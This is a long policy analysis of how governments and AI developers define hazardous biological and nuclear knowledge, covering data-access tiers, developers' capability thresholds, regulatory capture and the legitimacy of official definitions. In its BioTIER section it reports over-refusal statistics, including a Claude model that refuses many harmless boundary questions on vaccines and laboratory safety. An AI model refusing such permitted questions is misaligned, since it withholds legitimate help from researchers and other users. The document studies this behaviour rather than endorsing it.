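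The National Academies, by contrast, recommend that federal agencies pay for public biological datasets prepared for AI and treat high-quality data as a strategic asset. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology similarly urges Congress to create a single point of entry through which researchers can find good data. The commission presents this as a way to widen access, though it could also make it easier to check who is using sensitive files.

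In the protein study by Maiwald and his co-authors, filtering out viral proteins did little harm to predictions about other proteins, which answers part of the National Academies' argument. But the National Academies were concerned with harmful and useful predictions about viruses, and the filter weakened both. Nobody has yet shown that a filter can remove only the dangerous part of virology. The filter weakened predictions most for retroviruses, some of which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells.

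The BDL proposal's stronger reply is that it would manage access to data instead of excluding it from science. A qualified researcher could still train a model on BDL-4 data inside a secure environment. The scheme would check who requests the data and what leaves that environment, so it would not need to separate good predictions from bad ones in advance. A companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), compares this with privacy rules, under which scientists already accept limits on access to patients' data. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu said, as quoted by Newsmax, but she objected to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads it.

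Privacy rules have a mixed record. The National Academies describe an NIH genetic database whose access committee consisted entirely of federal employees, an arrangement many researchers disliked. Bloomfield and his co-authors insist on deadlines and appeals because, they say, NIH committees can take months and scientists find some decisions arbitrary. All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health data from volunteers, lets scientists build AI models inside its secure environment but not take them out. The National Academies doubt that such a programme is a suitable example for governing AI training data. The BDL proposal would impose a similar restriction on models trained with its most sensitive data.

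Emergencies are another difficulty. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, raises the question while praising the proposal. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine designers began work within days. The BDL proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. But when the genome appeared, officials had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and someone would have had to decide quickly that the outbreak was significant. Vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier research into the proteins of related coronaviruses, when no exemption would have applied. New protein structures would be at BDL-1, so researchers could still obtain them through managed access, but some measurements of immune evasion would be much harder to get.

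Costs could shut out smaller laboratories. The companion article calls on governments to ensure that security measures do not exclude researchers from poorer institutions and countries. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared computing platform, but user fees could help cover its running costs. A scientist in a country without an accredited institution might fail the identity check even if they could pay the fees.

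Restricting data also makes models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge what models can do when developers train them on proprietary or state-controlled datasets. A secure environment could reduce this problem if independent evaluators could also work inside it.

The authors argue that controls would help open science in two ways. If attackers could not get the data needed to retrain a model, developers would have less reason to keep its weights private. Common rules might also lead laboratories to record their results in compatible formats, which developers of biological models have long wanted. Agencies could pay for compatible formats without restricting anyone, as the National Academies recommend, so only the first benefit depends on the controls.

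A rule that bound privately funded scientists might also be challenged in court. The *Progressive* case left open whether the government may keep private people from publishing information they worked out themselves. A biologist who paid for her own measurements of a virus and wanted to publish them could raise that question again. The BDL paper acknowledges the importance of free expression and addresses it mainly by keeping the restrictions narrow.

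### No government has adopted the levels

By late November 2026 no government appeared to have adopted the BDL tiers or set up a Pathogen Data Board. NIH also does not seem to have issued the interim rules that the authors suggested as a fallback. Its notice on the new federal policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), concerns experiments it funds.

The idea has reached people close to government. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, has a section on governing biological data and an appendix on legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. In Britain, AISI researchers co-wrote the protein study, but its findings do not commit the government to anything.

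The White House group on AI and biology could take up the question, since its remit includes purely computational research. The July 2026 policy requires it to monitor developments but does not require it to classify data. Until a public body classifies the data, developers of biological models will keep choosing which viruses to leave out of their training data, as EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute did.

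## Developers still draw different lines

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all have testing agreements with CAISI, and all four have signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's Code. Their models should refuse roughly the same biology questions if these commitments determine what a chatbot may tell an ordinary user, but the refusals could differ widely if each company uses the official terms while still following its own definition.

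### How BioTIER compared the models

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark offers a rough test of where developers draw the line. Marshall and colleagues put its 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They think models should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them: 249 in the highest-risk tier and 149 in the middle tier, which is meant for vetted scientists. The other 144 are harmless. Sixty of these are deliberately close to the boundary, covering subjects such as vaccines, laboratory safety rules and biological weapons diplomacy, so a model that refuses everything about viruses will do badly on them.

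The researchers asked each question ten times, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks. They counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. When a model responded, three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A response that did so with a warning still counted as an answer, but one that gave only general background counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses.

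Refusal rates on the 398 restricted questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mistral's models refused between 9.1% and 10.2%, although Mistral has signed the same European Code as Anthropic. Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless questions than any other model, mostly ones near the boundary. It answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%.

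There were only 10 restricted questions that all 52 models refused in at least seven of ten runs. This figure depends heavily on the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1. It refused just 19 questions by the same measure, so the figure for all 52 models could not have been higher than 19.

Comparing the four companies with CAISI agreements is more useful here. The researchers tested one leading model from each in May and again on 2 July, with the same questions and grading.

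| Model | Developer | Restricted questions refused, May | Restricted questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |

In July, all four models refused about 40% of the restricted questions, and at least one model answered each of the rest. If each model's refusals were independent of the others', multiplying the four July refusal rates would give an expected overlap of only 25%. Across all 52 models, the stricter ones also refused most of what the more permissive ones refused, plus additional questions. Developers seem to rank biology questions in a broadly similar order of danger but start refusing at different points in the ranking. But Grok refused a somewhat different set of questions from models with similar scores, and Anthropic's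 models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

The refusal rates of three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 percentage points within weeks. Gemini's rate rose as its refusals shifted to a filter outside the model, which produced none of them in May and almost all of them in July. Google had signed its agreement with CAISI in May, so government testing may have prompted the change. But xAI signed in the same month and Grok became more permissive, so a definition shared by both companies cannot explain why their models moved in opposite directions.

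Refusal rates also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, and the same public rules applied to both. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the restricted questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to ASL-3, a set of stronger protections that Anthropic reserves for models above its own capability threshold.

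### Reasons for caution about refusal rates

SecureBio, a private organisation, developed BioTIER's hazard taxonomy with other research organisations and specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark but, according to the paper, had no role in the taxonomy, the questions or the analysis. A low score means that a model's behaviour departs from SecureBio's view of the hazard, and no public body has adopted that view.

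Some of the spread may come from reasonable disagreement about the middle tier. A model that refused everything in the highest-risk tier and answered everything in the middle one would score 63%, close to GPT-5.5's result in May. That disagreement doesn't explain the lowest scores, because even if all of DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals had fallen in the highest-risk tier, it would have refused only about 9% of that tier.

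Most of the 52 models answered every question on one subject, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. Even the four strictest Claude models let through up to 83% of the questions on it. Developers may all have overlooked a hazard, or they may have decided that the subject was safe to discuss. A public definition detailed enough to cover the subject would at least show whether officials consider it hazardous.

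A refusal rate is also weak evidence of what a model knows, because the graders did not check whether answers were correct. The larger gpt-oss model refused 47.1% of the restricted questions and the smaller one 37.1%, but OpenAI had filtered their training data, so some of their answers may have been useless to an attacker. A model that refuses a direct question may still answer it when jailbroken, which BioTIER does not test.

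The public definitions allow different policies because they mostly concern serious help towards a weapon. Under the Code, the test is whether a model "significantly" lowers barriers, and California's law refers to expert-level assistance. One developer could refuse all detailed virology while another answered most of it and looked for suspicious patterns of use, and both could claim to satisfy these texts. The tests also took place before August 2026, the earliest the Commission could enforce the Code. The differences in refusals are strong evidence that public definitions do not settle which questions developers refuse, but weaker evidence that the definitions have no influence, because a definition could affect when a company applies safeguards without changing which questions it blocks.

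### Three companies' thresholds

Capability thresholds are a fairer test of that influence because, like the public definitions, they describe how much a model helps someone cause a disaster. The latest versions, all dated between April and July 2026, are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Public definition cited |
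|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | None for either threshold |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention | The EU Code's wording for the general category; an American public health list as an example in the upper threshold |
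| Google | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of CBRN attacks causing significant harm | Gives the same people uplift that adds to the expected harm at a severe scale | A British government paper on safety processes, cited for the framework as a whole |

The three companies measure a model's help against different baselines. The baseline for OpenAI's lower threshold is the tools available in 2021, for both of Google's thresholds it is a world without generative AI, and for Anthropic's upper threshold it is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model might help a research team a great deal compared with no AI but only modestly compared with the models of 2023.

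Developers' thresholds also concern different people. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, whereas both of Google's thresholds concern people with fewer resources. OpenAI's lower threshold concerns novices, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version does not make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of them or all of them.

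Developers also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google covers them in the same sentence as biology, while Anthropic leaves them out of its two thresholds. OpenAI includes them in its general category but not in its upper two tiers. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and says it will keep working with national security officials on how to assess these risks.

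Anthropic departs furthest from official definitions. In a footnote, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and that it deals with California's law in separate documents. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, while Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions. When Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May 2026, it said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" and did not mention a request from a public body.

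When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning about marginal risk is sound, but it means that the most permissive capable model on the market can lead to looser restrictions on others. A fixed public definition would prevent this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

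The companies have also reached different conclusions about whether models from the same period cross their lower or critical thresholds. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic applied ASL-3-equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people who have basic training, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN but still took precautions. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in July that the company had not reached that level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The models may differ in ability, but the thresholds differ enough that even identical models could be classified differently.

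### OpenAI's tiers under European headings

OpenAI's framework is the clearest documentary evidence of relabelling. Its definition of CBRN risk repeats the European Code's almost word for word, including its two tests, lower barriers and greater impact. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These are California's thresholds, although California also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

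The tiers below these headings come from OpenAI. The second and third repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The Code appeared three months later, and California passed its law after that, so OpenAI put existing thresholds under headings that public bodies had written. The tiers' reference to a public health list also comes from the *Preparedness Framework*. The list covers the pathogens that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American agency, considers the gravest bioterrorism threats, and OpenAI uses them to show how dangerous a new agent would have to be.

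OpenAI (2026) was open about this when it announced the new framework, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it defines and manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The two documents may also define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider who read only the legal document, with its European wording, could easily overestimate how much of the threshold came from Europe.

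The Code requires each company to write its own acceptance criteria, and OpenAI did so. The relabelling, if that is the right word, follows from the European rules, because there was no public threshold for OpenAI to adopt.

The new headings did widen the document in one respect, by restoring risks that OpenAI had stopped tracking. In 2023 OpenAI tracked all four kinds of CBRN threat, as well as persuasion. Its 2025 policy kept only the biological and chemical categories of CBRN and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". The Code then required assessment of both CBRN risks and harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's 2026 framework includes both. The change is mostly nominal so far, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not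 written tiers for it.

These laws also make a company's published definitions enforceable, even though the company writes them itself. OpenAI could previously have abandoned its biological tiers without breaking any law. It has now designated the document that contains them as its framework under California's law, so the state can penalize it for not following them.

The tiers may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concluded that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. If the revision extends to biology, comparing the old and new versions would show whether any public definition has begun to affect the thresholds as well as the headings.

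### Where public bodies changed a safeguard

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from the NNSA's indicators. This is the strongest evidence against the relabelling reading, because the agency itself supplied part of the working definition, at least for one company and one kind of weapon.

The joint tests by CAISI and AISI had a narrower effect. They led Anthropic and OpenAI to repair their biological safeguards, but at Anthropic the standard was the company's own list of prohibited requests. Such repairs make safeguards harder to bypass but don't change which requests a company prohibits. They would also have little effect on results from a refusal benchmark such as BioTIER, because its questions are direct and don't use jailbreaks.

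These two cases suggest that, to change where a developer draws the line, a public body needs facts the developer lacks and must take part before the safeguards are built. The NNSA met both conditions when it worked with Anthropic on the nuclear classifier. For biology, CAISI and AISI have capable specialists, but much of what they know is also available to the companies, and they tested safeguards that already existed. A biological counterpart to the nuclear project would start with an official list of worrying requests and then check whether a company's filter caught them. A company could still refuse to use the list, but outsiders with access to both the official list and the company's own version could see exactly where the two disagreed.

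### Company language in official documents

Developers have also influenced governments, most visibly in procedures. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that exceeded a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes such requirements as if-then commitments. The following month, the British government published its paper on emerging safety processes, which included a section on "responsible capability scaling". Google now cites that paper in the first footnote of its framework, next to documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

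OpenAI credits the original proposal for such policies to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and the idea of adding safeguards as a hazard grows is much older than AI, so it would be too simple to say that Britain copied Anthropic. The British paper also dealt with how to manage risk, and borrowing a procedure from companies is different from borrowing their view of which virology is dangerous. But once officials accept that developers should set thresholds and respond to them, the developers' definitions of what is dangerous apply wherever the procedure provides none.

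The description of CBRN risk itself, by contrast, seems to have passed from public bodies to developers. President Biden's order of October 2023 referred to lowering barriers for people without expertise, the Code used similar language in 2025, and OpenAI adopted the Code's version in 2026. Shared wording doesn't prove where an idea began, however, because officials and company staff attend the same workshops and read the same research.

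Common templates will make the wording harder to trace. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework that developers can copy freely. It draws mainly on the European Code, and also on California's law and elements common to companies' existing policies. METR does not present it as a recommendation or claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A developer that used the template would produce a document that does not distinguish legal requirements from industry habits. A regulator who later used that document as a model could adopt a company's phrase as official wording without knowing its source.

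## Capture and legitimacy across the cases

Public bodies have helped to define hazardous knowledge under very different arrangements, which the table compares.

| Case | Subject of the definition | Author | Legal basis | Public text? | Who can contest it | Working definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA indicators | Signs that a conversation concerns developing nuclear weapons | The NNSA; Anthropic built the classifier | Voluntary partnership | No | Apparently only the NNSA and Anthropic | Yes, for monitoring at one company |
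| CAISI tests, including DualChem | Dual-use questions for scoring models | CAISI, other agencies and Scale AI | Voluntary agreements | Some scores, not the questions | Developers, informally | For scoring only |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons | State legislature | Statute | Yes | Voters, legislators and, if the state sues, the developer in court | No |
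| AISI tests | Private question sets and skills such as recreating a virus | AISI's specialists | Voluntary agreements | Summaries | Developers, informally | For scoring only |
| *Deep Ignorance* filter | Text close to biological weapons knowledge | Researchers, using WMDP's papers | None; a research project | The method, not the removed documents | Other researchers | Yes, in experimental models |
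| EU Code of Practice | CBRN as a risk that signatories must assess | Experts whom the AI Office appointed | AI Act; signing is voluntary | Yes | Participants in the drafting; fined companies in court | No |
| China's 2025 standard | 29 risks in training data, none about weapons | Standards bodies, with companies and a police institute | Recommended standard tied to a security assessment | Yes | People who comment on drafts | Partly, for other subjects |
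| US select agent list | About 60 pathogens and toxins | Health and Agriculture departments | Statute | Yes | Anyone, through public comment; courts | For laboratory samples, not for text |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Five levels of viral data | Academics; later a public board | None yet | Yes | Scientists, through appeals, if Congress adopts the plan | Not yet |

None of the cases combines a detailed definition of weapons knowledge with a public text and a way to contest it. The NNSA wrote detailed indicators and keeps them secret, while legislators and the Code's drafters worked largely in public and left the details to developers. This is partly because a detailed public list could help an attacker. But the lack of a detailed definition that outsiders can read and contest also gives companies room to shape the details, and it can make a restriction look more official than it is.

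### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts his view that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. In his model, established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because these keep newcomers out. Later researchers also count rules that are too weak or unenforced as capture.

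In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy captured if it goes against the public interest as a result of industry influence. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote unaided and good rules that a company suggested.

The study drew on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with AI policy experts, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed rules that might shut out competitors. The interviews took place before the NNSA began testing Claude and before the EU Code existed, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of whether it has succeeded since.

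The public interest is hard to define. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The difficulty also arises in biology, where a stricter definition of hazardous knowledge gives attackers less help but withholds more from vaccine researchers. A company that argues for a looser definition may be right about the science even if it is also protecting its sales.

### Money and staff

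Money can reach both officials and the specialists they rely on. Political money may have mattered most for New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. A month later Governor Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on the amendments that weakened it.

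Andreessen Horowitz had already promised in 2023 to fund candidates who shared its views. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The order of events in New York is consistent with industry pressure, but only evidence from inside the negotiations could show that this pressure changed the bill.

The specialists' funding is easier to document. AI companies helped to fund BioTIER, and its maker, SecureBio, now belongs to the consortium that writes tests for the EU's AI Office. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, CAISI's partner on DualChem. In both cases, developers' money goes to people who help a government decide what to measure. This creates an opportunity for influence, but so far there is no sign that anyone has used it, and BioTIER reflects poorly on several large developers.

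Press coverage gives a wider view but cannot settle such cases. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around four events, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the British AI summit. It found 249 instances that fitted a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common, along with violations and disputed readings of laws on privacy, copyright and other subjects. The count documents how companies behave and campaign but does not measure whether a rule changed as a result. A claim that a particular rule stifles innovation may also be true.

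People move between developers and the institutes that test them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI before leading AI safety work at the American institute. That institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving the government. Hiring from developers gave the institutes people who knew how to test a frontier model. These moves also mean that an official may be judging former colleagues or a future employer, but there is no public evidence that any of the three softened a finding.

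Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently raised a case with a clearer link between a job and a rule. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. That dispute was about which developers the Act would bind, not the meaning of CBRN.

### Information and shared assumptions

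Governments can learn some things about AI models only with the developers' help. In nine of the 17 interviews, companies' control of information was identified as an important channel of influence, because they can withhold important facts or choose favourable ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats a warning that safety institutes must work closely with companies to get access to models, which creates a risk of capture and reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement.

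Some of this dependence is documented. For example, AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. In CAISI and AISI's joint tests of Anthropic's safeguards, the company's own list of prohibited requests determined the result.

Whether that amounts to capture depends on how the result is used. A tester who wants to know if a safeguard can be bypassed may reasonably start with the rule the safeguard is meant to enforce. But if a government cited the result as proof that the company prohibits the right biological knowledge, it would be endorsing a judgment the testers had not made.

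In the NNSA case, by contrast, Anthropic depended on the agency because it lacked the agency's classified knowledge. This makes it unlikely that the company captured the indicators themselves, though it had more influence over the later steps.

Influence through shared assumptions is harder to trace because nobody has to request anything. Officials and company staff may attend the same events, respect the same experts and come to see a problem in the same way. A related channel, agenda-setting, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other. Some interviewees worried that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. The EU's Code, which followed less than a year and a half later, requires very similar policies.

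One interviewee's explanation for this sort of outcome was that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, since compliance then costs them little and competitors have to match it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code. It adds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulatory instruments compared with earlier European rules.

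There is good evidence that industry influenced the procedure, but it meets only one of Wei and colleagues' conditions. Meeting the other would require showing that a better public threshold was available and that industry kept it out. The evidence points against industry influence on the category of hazard itself, since CBRN stayed on the Code's compulsory list.

### How much dependence is unavoidable

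Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need technical expertise and need to know what companies are building. A public body that refused all contact with developers to avoid their influence would know little about their unreleased models.

This defence works better for access to models than for the definition of a hazard. Developers control access to their models, but most experts in virology and weapons design work outside AI companies. An agency may need Anthropic's help to find out what Claude can do, but it can ask those experts which laboratory skills would worry them.

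Legal powers like the AI Office's can reduce dependence on goodwill, but the office still needs people who can interpret what it receives. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, urge the office to hire more technical experts and cite AISI's 250 employees as an example. CAISI is weaker in both legal powers and expertise because it cannot compel access and has a small budget.

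Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. One interviewee thought the period before anyone writes a draft might be the most important, because the first draft determines how everyone later discusses the problem. An agency defining a hazard could follow this advice by having its own specialists list worrying requests before they see the company's list. It could also publish the changes between drafts, name whoever proposed each one, and require its contractors to disclose money from developers.

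One interviewee expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Rules that stop staff from moving between companies and government would also keep out some of the people who best understand the models. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco industry and favour binding rules for contact between governments and companies. The comparison with tobacco works for gifts and private meetings but less well for testing, because testing an unreleased model requires its developer's cooperation, whereas health officials could establish that smoking causes cancer without help from cigarette companies.

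### When the government does the pressing

A government can also use its power over a company for political ends. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to major AI companies alleging political bias in how their chatbots spoke about and ranked President Trump. He threatened to investigate the companies under laws against deceptive advertising if they did not provide data, according to Persuasion's *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights*. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer, in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not entitle him to use it as a threat over such a complaint.

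The federal break with Anthropic was similar, if Grossi (2026) is right. Before the California ruling, she argued in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* that the government's measures were punishment for protected speech. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model in that dispute, so political pressure can reduce refusals as well as add to them.

Both kinds of pressure matter for weapons knowledge because a joint project puts an agency in working contact with the team that runs a company's filters. An official could use that contact to ask for something unrelated to weapons, and the public might never hear of it. A company that depends on government contracts would find it hard to refuse. The NNSA's narrow mandate offers some protection, but an instruction could also come from elsewhere in the government.

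### Why anyone should accept an official definition

A biologist might ask a chatbot how to grow more of a virus in cell culture and be refused. She may think the refusal is mistaken but still accept that whoever made the rule had the right to make it. She would then regard the rule as legitimate, and political theorists have offered several grounds for that view.

Max Weber described legal authority, under which people accept a rule because whoever made it had the lawful power to do so, whatever they think of its content. Fair procedure is a separate reason to accept a rule. It lets the people affected argue their case before the decision, get an answer and appeal, and an official with full legal authority may offer them none of this.

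Other theorists base legitimacy on results. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, argued that a government can earn acceptance by solving problems that citizens cannot solve alone. Joseph Raz applied a related idea to individuals in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate for people who would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them if they followed its directives instead of their own judgment.

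In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people who exercise state power over fundamental matters should justify it with public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept.

A company can claim some of this support for its private definition, because it owns the service, may know its model well, and can explain its policy. The biologist has no vote and usually no appeal, but she can try another chatbot, and BioTIER's results suggest that one will often answer. A public definition has to offer her something better than the ability to switch chatbots.

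### What each arrangement can offer

The NNSA's secret list does best on Raz's test. Almost nobody outside the weapons programme can judge which nuclear questions are dangerous, so a company that wants to prevent proliferation will probably do better by following the agency than by guessing. The list's aim also has a public reason that nearly everyone accepts, namely that a chatbot should not help people build nuclear weapons.

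The list does worse on the other grounds. Congress gave the agency responsibility for the American stockpile, but its role in Anthropic's classifier rests on the company's consent. The agency cannot publicly explain why a particular indicator is on the list. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps the rules secret fails to make law at all, because people cannot follow rules they cannot read. Similarly, a nuclear engineering student who cannot see the list does not know how to phrase an innocent question to avoid a false alarm.

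Voluntary testing gives CAISI and AISI no authority over anyone. The developer consents to the test, but its customers do not and have no part in choosing the questions. People can still come to accept the tests because of their results and the published reasons behind them. For example, a virologist can dispute AISI's choice of virus recreation as the skill to test. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outside experts have much less to examine and dispute.

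The EU's Code has a stronger claim to fair procedure, since it had nearly 1,000 participants. But no EU legislation regulates how the Commission should develop such codes, according to Torchio and Goodger, so the Commission decided much of the process itself. Experts in the working groups reported a marked loss of transparency in the last months, when the drafters were making some of the most contested changes. Torchio and Goodger still think the Commission mostly ran an inclusive process well.

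That procedure can justify the duty to assess CBRN risk, but not the tiers that each company then writes for itself, because the participants never reviewed those tiers.

A statute such as California's SB 53 has the clearest authority, because elected legislators debated and passed it in public and can change it. It also gives a public reason for regulating models that could contribute to mass casualties. However, it leaves the details to developers, so it does not explain why a model refuses a particular request.

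The select agent list is the closest existing example of detailed rules with support on all these grounds. Congress set the criteria, anyone can comment on proposed changes, and the departments eventually removed the *Brucella* species that researchers had complained about. The list has this support partly because naming a pathogen reveals very little. A list of laboratory techniques that worry officials would be harder to publish, although the proposed Pathogen Data Board could at least hear appeals.

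Authority and publication alone do not make a standard legitimate. China publishes its standards, but people who object to the political entries cannot safely campaign against them or vote out the government that approved them.

### Would keeping officials out protect speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from abridging the freedom of speech but leaves private companies free to refuse any request. Someone who fears censorship might therefore want officials to have no part in defining hazardous knowledge. A company's bad rule affects its own customers, who can switch to another company, but they would have no alternative if every developer adopted one official list, and the officials who wrote it might have political motives.

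The constitutional limit also gives people a remedy against public rules that they lack against private ones. If Congress ordered chatbots to refuse a class of biology questions, a developer could sue and the government would have to justify the order. Nobody can bring that case against Anthropic's own content policy. The greatest danger is that officials informally cause a restriction and the company presents it as its own decision. The restriction then has the government's power behind it, but a court has no order to review.

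Courts have not settled how much of this law protects chatbots. One of the first judges to consider the question doubted that a language model's output is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this ruling would let the government dictate what models say. Reason (2026) reported that others, including the law professor Jess Miers, compare a developer to an editor who selects and arranges material. On Miers's view, a government that forced a developer to refuse virology questions would be interfering with the developer's own expression. Users also have an interest, because American courts recognise a right to receive information.

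Speech does not lose constitutional protection just because its subject is dangerous. Since 1999 federal law has made it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A law that banned chatbots from explaining published virology to anyone, whatever the person's purpose, would go much further and would probably face a serious challenge. Voluntary cooperation avoids that challenge, which gives officials a reason to prefer it.

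### From a Rhode Island blacklist to the NRA

American courts dealt with informal censorship long before chatbots existed. In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect the morals of young people. The commission wrote to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor, listing books and magazines it found objectionable, including *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. The letters thanked the distributor for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution. After a letter arrived, a police officer would usually visit to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies.

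In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission was running a system of informal censorship, rejecting the state's argument that it only gave advice the distributor was free to ignore. The commission listed the books without first giving the publishers notice or a hearing, and no court reviewed its decisions. The attorney general conceded that several of the books were not legally obscene.

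The Constitution does not protect obscenity, but the Supreme Court observed that only a "dim and uncertain line" often separates it from protected speech, so the Court insisted on careful procedures. Dual-use biology raises the same difficulty, because a government may have good grounds to suppress a recipe for a weapon but none to suppress closely related vaccine research.

Justice Harlan dissented. He thought the commission's letters were too heavy-handed but that the state could fix this. He also pointed out that the publishers and distributors were substantial businesses that could go to court or wait to be prosecuted. One could make the same argument about OpenAI or Google, which can afford better lawyers than a Rhode Island book wholesaler.

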